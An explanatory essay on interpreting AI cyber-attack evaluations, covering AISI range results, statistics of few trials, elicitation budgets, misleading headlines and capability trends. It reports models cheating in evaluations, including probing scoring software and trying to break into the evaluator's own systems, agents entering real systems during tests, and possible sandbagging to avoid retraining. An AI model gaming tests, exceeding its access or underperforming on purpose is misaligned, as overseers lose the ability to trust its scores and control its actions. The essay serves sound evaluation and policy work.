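AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests of the model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. On expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. (The institute's later comparison with GPT-5.5 puts it at 68.6%, and nothing here depends on the difference.)

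The institute also tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to get from initial exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

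Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps combines three complete runs with seven failures. The complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the failures averaged about 18, only slightly more than the older Opus 4.6. An attacker who can keep trying would care mainly about the complete runs.

Conditions on the range were easy. AISI explicitly directed the model to attack and gave it access to the network. There were no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had gained access to the network. It couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

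This is a good restatement. "Small", "weakly defended" and the condition about access each reflect a feature of the range, and "at least" allows that the model may be able to do more. The weak point is "capable", because the model failed seven times in ten. If failed attempts have no consequences, a 30% success rate is enough to justify the word, since an attacker with five independent tries would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a monitored network, the first failed attempt might get the attacker detected and shut out. The range didn't penalize failure, so its results can't show which case is closer to the truth.

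Failures also need careful interpretation. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. In May, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve both ranges, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

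### How much ten attempts can show

Yellow's headline gives the number of attempts, which is more useful than "solves" alone, but ten attempts are very few. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10, its true success rate on that range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. There would be less than a 2.5% chance of three or more successes if the true rate were below 7%, or of three or fewer if it were above 65%.

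The improvement from 3 to 6 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones is therefore less certain than it looks. The interval for 6 of 10 runs from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps widely with the interval for 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would have at least six of those successes by chance about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved, makes a real improvement more likely.

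gentic.news reported that GPT-5.5 "matches" Mythos Preview at attacking a full network, after GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. (Yellow gives GPT-5.5 3 in 10.) The data don't show which model is better, or that the two are equal. True success rates of 10% and 50% could both easily produce results like these, and they would mean very different things to an attacker. People made the same mistake about the biology studies of 2024, when they took "no significant difference" to mean "no difference".

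### Zero Energy's defences

AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. It built the Zero Energy range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers worked out in advance how attackers might approach the network, and security experts then reviewed it, according to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report by AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find.

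Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test network had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. This puts it somewhere between a range without defenders and one with them. It also had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9 notes that the network's small size gives an attacker fewer ways in but also makes it easier to navigate.

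GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI was also struck that both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which it hadn't seen any model do on its ranges before.

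The set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but they effectively started as an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The result is good evidence about what the models can do once they are inside, but weaker evidence about whether they could get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

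Twelve successes out of twelve support a true success rate of at least 78%, because at any lower rate a perfect record would have less than a 5% chance. For GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 the figure is 76%. (Counting its interrupted run as a failure would lower this to about 66%, but there is no good reason to do so.)

These percentages apply only to Zero Energy. Twelve attempts on one network provide a lot of evidence about that network but little about others. Suppose Zero Energy were chosen at random from all the networks secured to its standard, and that the model could beat each of them either always or never. Beating one network out of one would then support only the claim that the model can beat at least 5% of them. That figure is too low as a best guess, since the designers followed common defensive practices and nobody planted a weakness, but settling the question would require attempts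 on several different networks rather than more attempts on this one.

### Whether the target was "hardened"

Irregular reached an apparently opposite conclusion about one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI thought its own results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, and one criterion for that rating is a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

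Both findings can be correct, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A network can be called hardened because its designers followed good practice, and still be much easier to attack than one with a skilled team watching it. An official who reads that AI can defeat "hardened" networks needs to know which defences those networks had.

Irregular's other scores suggest that the missing defenders matter. On its short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. But on tasks about evading detection, an ability Zero Energy didn't test, they scored 52% and 51%.

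There is less evidence from cyber ranges with active defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. Alias Robotics, the company behind the CAI agent, develops such tools, so it has an interest in the result. Even so, such a wide spread suggests that no single figure could describe how well AI attacks a defended network.

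### "In five hours"

AISI's introduction to the Zero Energy results mentions the disabled safeguards directly after the successes and adds that the results don't reflect public use. Digital Journal's headline, "crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test", omits the safeguards, the lack of defenders and the models' head start. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) and Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026) omit the same details and use the time of the fastest run, although the median was nearly three times as long.

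The writers of these headlines also left out two facts that make the result more impressive: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time, and AISI hadn't planted a way in. In its summary line, Euronews fairly quotes AISI's warning that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that the models can probably do more. But this is the only one of AISI's qualifications in the line, and the one that makes the result sound more alarming.

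Another popular comparison, which Chen put in a subheading, was that experts took five months to set the problem and AI took five hours to solve it. The five months are the time AISI spent building the range. Both figures are correct, but Thesis9 points out that they compare building a test with passing it. Comparing the models with human hackers would require having human hackers attack the same network.

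The headlines were partly right. OpenAI's models did beat the institute's hardest range, which the institute had expected to remain unbeaten for much longer. But readers would be wrong to conclude that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could do the same to a real company in an afternoon.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had the remaining 8.5% chance of getting past the model, somebody who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But a complete attack would take much more than one answer, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky. The safeguards make an attack much harder but not impossible, so neither the range result nor the refusal rate measures what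 an ordinary user could achieve.

### How the National Cyber Security Centre used the result

The NCSC responded the same day with a post by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The title refers to capability, which is what AISI had tested. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Haigh warned against reading the results as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

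Haigh's statement that the newest models could probably compromise some British networks referred particularly to those that fall short of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic security, or of the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. The centre also expected such attacks to be detectable, but this is less reassuring because organisations with poor basic security tend not to be good at noticing intruders.

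The post also explains why a test without safeguards matters to organisations whose attackers have only today's public products. AISI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best ones by four to six months, and the NCSC expects them to reach a comparable level of hacking ability during 2027. Users can remove the safeguards from those models. The qualification "safeguards off" is therefore important for a claim about what the public can do with Astra in December 2026, but much less important for a company deciding how to protect its network next year.

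### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Tests on real software avoid the artificial networks but have their own problems. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses flaws in real software. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about some of the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, the claim "scores 100% at exploiting real software" would mislead anyone who assumed it covered the flaws that attackers will look for next.

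Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting one, and claims about each need their own evidence. Alias Robotics accused American companies of "making a lot of noise" about Mythos Preview, which it described as a model for finding unknown flaws. AISI's tests show that the model was better than earlier models at attacking simulated networks, but not how good it was at finding unknown flaws in real products. AISI planned to track that later.

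Since then, some evidence about real products has appeared. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI's testers saw GPT-6 Astra find and combine two flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that the developers of Linux had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month and that AI was speeding up both discovery and repair. These examples involve other models and tools, so they don't show what Mythos Preview added, but they make it harder to argue that AI's effect on finding flaws is small.

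Horne also warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. This was a forecast, and at the time experts hadn't seen an increase in exploited flaws to match the number that companies were finding and fixing.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models got into real systems during security evaluations. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and reports that in most cases the models used basic means, such as exposed passwords or other credentials. Until then, a sceptic could say that the ranges were artificial and that success on them might not carry over to the internet.

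One of these incidents involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Axios, OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for testing, and the company wrote in a blog post that it believed the safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. It based that belief on its own tests after the event. OpenAI has also said that Astra wasn't involved, so the incident can't confirm the Zero Energy result in the real world.

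The incidents show that AI agents can break into some real systems, including ones that nobody prepared for them, so it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the range results as possible only in simulation. The incidents also support the NCSC's view that many real networks are easier to attack than a carefully designed range, since a model that finds a working password doesn't need to do original security research.

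These break-ins don't establish a success rate, which would also require knowing how many systems the agents tried and failed to enter. They also don't show that a model could defeat a well-defended organisation, because the agents mostly succeeded where the defences were poor. An official could accurately say that "AI agents have broken into real systems during tests, mostly by simple methods and sometimes with safeguards off". Saying "AI can now hack real companies" would leave out nearly everything that helps a company judge its own risk.

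The incidents also complicate the earlier risk formula, in which the number of attempts seemed to depend on how many people wanted to attack. Nobody at these companies meant to harm the systems their models entered. Restricting a model to trusted users reduces deliberate attacks but doesn't prevent an attempt that starts with a trusted user's mistake.

### Attacks by people who meant it

Deliberate AI-assisted attacks have also become more common, with the NCSC reporting in late November a "marked rise" since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described attackers using software built to run AI agents in authorised security tests. The NCSC said that AI was making attackers faster and more persistent, and cutting their costs.

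This is compatible with the statement three weeks earlier that nobody had yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of flaws being found, because the two statements are about different quantities. AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays the same, if attackers who would have struck anyway start using AI. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month and the number that involve AI grows from 50 to 200 (invented figures). AI-assisted attacks have then quadrupled, but AI may not have caused any extra attacks. To show that AI had added to the harm, the NCSC would need an estimate of what the attackers would have done without it.

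According to the NCSC, none of the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting was new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no ability that wasn't already available. The evidence is that AI makes existing ways of breaking in cheaper and faster, though a headline about "AI-driven attacks" can easily suggest that the methods are new.

Many of the attackers were also using cheap models that anyone can download, or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers, so the rise is poor evidence of what attackers could do with Mythos Preview or GPT-6.2 Astra. It shows that attackers don't need a model that can solve Zero Energy as long as so many organisations leave familiar weaknesses unfixed.

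## Scores as lower bounds

AISI described its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the same is true of many other evaluations. A success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may only mean that the evaluators gave it poor tools, too few attempts or too little computing power. Evaluators therefore often treat a score as a lower bound on what the model can do.

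Better elicitation can raise a model's score far above its first result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* gives an example from 2024. On a test called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

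### What a larger budget buys

The computing budget is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually stop a run after a set number of tokens. For years this limit made little difference, because models soon got stuck and extra tokens didn't help.

In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), the institute and Irregular each tested models on a selection of their private hacking tasks with a much larger budget than usual, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 rounds of action at Irregular. Success rates rose for all the models, and those released since November 2025 gained the most. Models failed about 8% of AISI's tasks with 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage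 points.

AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an ordinary criminal could afford the larger budget too. The post also gives an illustration in which a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens "might" reach 30% at 50 million. Dropping the "might" from a briefing would make this look like a finding.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, covers more fields and explains why a fixed token budget hides the most impressive abilities. The longer a task takes a skilled person, the more tokens a model needs for it, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a person about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

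With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, AISI estimated that leading models could reliably (80% of the time) do hacking tasks that take humans up to about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. The larger budget also made the past year's progress look about 60% faster, which would shorten a doubling time of five months, for example, to about three.

How much a larger token budget raises scores depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering tests by about 25%, but some evaluators already allow far more than 1 million on those tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, reports how much models gained beyond the largest budgets in common use. The gains were only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage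 points on the two software tests, and 0.3 points on a medical test. They were about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

AISI wrote that tests with fixed budgets "can" underestimate AI agents. The Decoder overstated this finding in its headline, which was that standard benchmarks systematically underestimate agents. On the medical test, the usual budget was enough.

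McFadyen and colleagues also gave models credit for a task if any of up to 999 submissions was right. In the hacking tests, the models learned at once whether they had succeeded, which is reasonable because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked. But a novice who gets ten different answers to a biology question may not know which one to trust. In runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests when the team counted only the first or last submission. A generous scoring rule can therefore produce a higher score than a user would get.

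### Leaked answers, cheating and easy settings

A score is a lower bound only if the model solved the tasks as the evaluators intended. The model may instead have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a popular test of 500 real programming problems. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some of the problems or the exact fixes human programmers had written. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible with the information given.

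The same test also made models look worse than they were. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common fault was an automatic check that rejected correct solutions. If no model could fairly solve those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and nobody could tell from that figure how much came from skill rather than memory.

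Models can also cheat during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model the institute checked with an automated monitor tried to cheat in some runs of its hacking evaluations. Some searched the internet for the solution, while others attacked systems that weren't the target or probed the scoring software. One task had no solution because AISI had set it up wrongly, and the model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage.

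Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published figures. The monitor may miss cases, so the rate it detects is a lower bound on the true rate.

Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. CAISI searched its older test records and found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests. On 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three cases of GPT-5 looking up the solution online and one of OpenAI's o3 doing the same. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but flooded it with random data instead. This took the server down but didn't demonstrate the skill the test was meant to measure.

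The effect on a score ranges from trivial to severe. Anthropic lowered one of Claude Opus 4.6's scores on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three more answers the model had obtained in unintended ways. By contrast, METR (2026) could not reliably estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
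|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, so the headline of Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* is fair. The first row is the safest choice for a lower bound, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. When Anthropic removed the leaks behind 11 suspect answers in another version of its web-search test and ran those problems again, the model still got 8 right.

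Bigger budgets may make cheating more common. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more often when they reasoned longer. An evaluator who raises the budget to avoid underestimating a model therefore has more reason to check how it succeeded.

Easy settings cause a similar problem even when the model follows the rules. The Last Ones is a small, undefended network, so a success rate on it is a lower bound only for similar networks.

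A lower bound on a model's performance does not give a lower bound on harm, since the model may add nothing to the tools that criminals already have. An evaluation can support the claim that a model can complete at least 70% of expert hacking tasks, but the claim that it poses at least a serious risk would also need evidence about attackers and their targets.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators also assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked which came from tests. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the models would rank them correctly about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three closed-model companies did best.

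This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they act on that recognition. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, detected the distinction between tests and other interactions in the internal activity of six open models, but this doesn't show that the models act on it either. Evidence about behaviour is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which models were more sensitive to safety tests than to capability tests, and another in which models that mentioned being tested didn't behave very differently.

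IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal. Its score would still be a valid lower bound, but it would be further below the model's real ability. In tests of safeguards, if a model refuses dangerous requests more often when it recognises a test, the measured refusal rate will be higher than the rate attackers encounter, so evaluators should not report it as a lower bound.

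### No success in ten runs

A model that scores zero on a task may still be able to do it some of the time, though officials may be most tempted to treat a score as the model's limit when it is zero. If a model's true success rate were 10%, it would still fail all ten of its runs about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At a true rate of 26%, it would fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). By the usual 5% convention, ten failures therefore rule out only success rates above about 26%.

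More runs narrow the range. The last column uses AISI's average of $10 a run.

| Runs, all of them failures | Highest success rate not ruled out | Cost for one task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $100 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $300 |
| 100 | 3.0% | $1,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | $3,000 |

These figures apply only to the prompts, tools and budget that the evaluators used, because more runs reduce the effect of chance but don't correct for poor elicitation. If the evaluators had run The Last Ones 1,000 times with 10 million tokens a run, every run would probably have failed, and the same calculation would have put the success rate below 0.3%. But with a large enough budget, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

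### Whether failing a test means lacking the ability

Many safety decisions still depend on a model's failure to show an ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design safer stand-in tasks for each, and try to get the model to do them. If the model fails, they assume it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

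Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that this conclusion needs several assumptions that developers rarely state. The evaluators must have thought of every way an attacker could use the model. Each stand-in task must test an ability the model would need to cause the harm, because failing the task proves little if there is another way to cause the same harm. The evaluators must also have drawn out enough of the model's ability.

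They want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and they think development should stop if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even to a government that refused to stop development on these grounds. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes a more flexible approach, in which the evidence required depends on how severe a possible mistake would be and whether anyone could reverse it.

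Barnett and Thiergart say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Nobody has a reliable way to tell when elicitation is complete, and models may succeed with later tools at tasks they previously failed, as they did with Project Naptime's.

A model's failure on a test can be good evidence that it lacks an ability, even though it isn't proof. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If the test would detect the ability 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If poor elicitation means that the test would detect it only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 41%. The official therefore needs to know how likely the test was to detect the ability if the model had it.

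Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators are in a better position when the risk is misuse, at least in principle. Evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers could, not find everything it could ever do. They may manage this if they can retrain the model and remove its refusals while the public has only monitored access. Once the weights are public or stolen, attackers can do the same and have more time.

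### How a lower bound could be proved wrong

A claim of the form "at least this much, possibly more" may seem impossible to disprove. If a later test gives a higher score, the evaluators were right, and if it doesn't, they can say the ability is still hidden.

A score isn't always a lower bound, because leaked answers or cheating can inflate it. The claim that a model may be able to do more than it scored is harder to refute, and evaluators can make it testable only by committing to a number. They first need to state the effort behind the score: the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the time people spent improving the set-up. They can then estimate how much higher the score would be with more effort.

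For example, suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 10 million tokens and 25% with 20 million. If every doubling adds another five percentage points, it should solve about 37% with 100 million. Anyone with access to the model can check that prediction, and a score that stayed at 25% would show it was wrong.

AISI is developing methods of this kind. It wants to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones, and to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues warn that even if performance levels off, different supporting software could make it start rising again.

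The estimate therefore also needs an expiry date. Evaluators could say it holds for six months, or until somebody releases much better software for running the model. After that, an official should ask for a new test rather than cite the old result.

### "Scored", "can", "can at least" and "did not"

The verb affects how far a lay reader will generalise. Neither AISI nor Barnett and Thiergart tested how readers understand these wordings, so the second column is a judgement based on the words' ordinary meanings.

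| Wording | What a lay reader is likely to believe |
|---|---|
| "The model scored 30% on a set of hacking tasks" | The model fails at most hacking, and 30% measures its ability as an exam mark would |
| "The model can hack company networks" | It usually succeeds, and against real companies |
| "The model can at least take over a small, undefended network" | It succeeds on easy targets and may manage harder ones |
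| "The model did not take over the network in ten runs of 10 million tokens each" | It failed this time, and a bigger effort might turn out differently |

"Scored" is the most accurate of these words but the least helpful, because readers can't tell from it that a larger budget might have doubled the figure. "Can" leaves out both the success rate and the setting. "Can at least", which AISI used for Mythos Preview's attacks on weakly defended networks, indicates that the model may be able to do more, but not how much more. It also makes the lower bound sound certain, so evaluators should use it only after checking for leaked answers and cheating.

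"Did not" is the right wording for a failure, as long as the same sentence states the effort. If it omits the ten runs and the 10 million tokens, a reader will probably take "did not" to mean "cannot".

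## Reporting a trend instead of a single model's score

Even a carefully reported score goes out of date. If an official spends a year writing a rule based on test results for the best current model, serious hackers may have switched to better models by the time the rule is finished. A newer version of Mythos Preview beat AISI's first results for the model after about a month.

Planning a year ahead requires an estimate of how fast scores are changing. Suppose the best model can complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour. If that task length doubles every 8 months, it will reach 2.8 hours after one year (2 to the power of 12 ÷ 8) and 8 hours after two. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it will reach 5.9 hours after one year and 34 after two. A rule written for one-hour tasks would be out of date either way, but by very different amounts, so an official needs to know how reliable the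 estimate of the doubling time is.

### How researchers build a trend

METR introduced the best-known method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The method measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

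A hypothetical model succeeds at 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is half an hour, so a briefing that gives a horizon without its success rate could mislead readers by a factor of four about the length of task the model can handle.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, and models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete. A model's success rate also varies between tasks near its horizon, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

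METR estimates the trend by plotting the horizons of successive leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fitting a line. If the horizon grew from 15 minutes to 2 hours in 15 months, it would have doubled three times, so the doubling time would be five months.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated. The long-run estimate stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval from 107 to 161. The estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. METR attributes part of the change to the new tasks, so reporting all of it as faster AI progress would be wrong.

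### AISI's figures for hacking

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combines AISI's tests of models released between 2022 and October 2025. Many of its charts plot the best score so far, so the lines can level off but never fall. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete with a 50% success rate grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It gave a doubling time of roughly eight months "as an estimated upper bound", so progress may have been faster. Experts estimated the task lengths, and AISI wrote that the report should not be read as a forecast.

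AISI's executive summary left out the 50% success rate and the fact that eight months was an upper bound on the doubling time. It also said that "performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", which is a different claim, since a success rate of 60% can't double. The UK government's press release was more precise, referring to the duration of "some cyber tasks", but it omitted the same two details. An official would have taken eight months as the best estimate.

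AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives a shorter doubling time. It reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The estimate is for an 80% success rate on self-contained tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest.

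The fall from 8 months to 4.7 doesn't measure how much progress sped up over that winter, because the December chart goes back to early 2023, while the newer figure starts in late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. AISI checked whether the newer figure depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. This gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. That range doesn't account for errors in the task lengths or the choice of tasks, so the full uncertainty is wider.

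Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in a statement quoted by longform.social that hacking abilities were "advancing much faster than we expected". This was fair, but he also said the advances were already starting to create real risks for organisations, which a trend in test scores can't establish.

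Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quoted AISI's warning that the evidence doesn't show how the pace will change or how models would perform against defended systems. By contrast, the title of Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) invites comparison with a trend in computer chips that lasted for decades, but AISI's fitted curve covered less than two years, and AISI had written that it was neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

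### How far behind the open models are

Officials can also use the lag between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On the longer cyber ranges, it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges.

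Other estimates are similar. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an earlier open model, 5.7 months behind. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The lag is useful because an official doesn't have to guess what future models will be able to do. Testers have already seen the ability in a closed model, so the official only has to estimate when attackers will get it without safeguards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would have put an equally capable open model between August and November. That is enough time to patch systems and replace weak passwords, but not to pass a law that takes a year.

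The lag could also be longer for an unusually large advance. AISI warned that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In late July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to become downloadable, was still well below the newest closed models.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the lag of 4 to 7 months accurately, but "catching up" is true only in months. When progress speeds up, the lag can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. If the best closed models double their task length every eight months and open models are eight months behind, the closed models can do tasks twice as long. That is still true if the doubling time and the lag both fall to five months.

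### Whether the line can be trusted

A trend describes only the kind of task behind it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR itself found that AI does worse on messier work. Three sets of tasks give very different results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6:

| Tasks | Time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's, mostly software | About 12 hours | 2.9 months since 2024 |
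| *WeirdML Time Horizons*, unusual machine-learning problems | About 38 hours | 4.8 months since mid-2023 |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* | About 3 hours | 5.7 months since 2024 |

The horizons differ by a factor of 12 but the doubling times by only a factor of 2, so the doubling time is safer to report. The difference in doubling times still matters, because the horizon grows about 17-fold a year if it doubles every 2.9 months and about 4-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

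In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. His comparison depends on converting a general index of AI ability into task lengths, and critics have questioned whether that index is suitable. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to apply a trend from tidy tasks to whole jobs.

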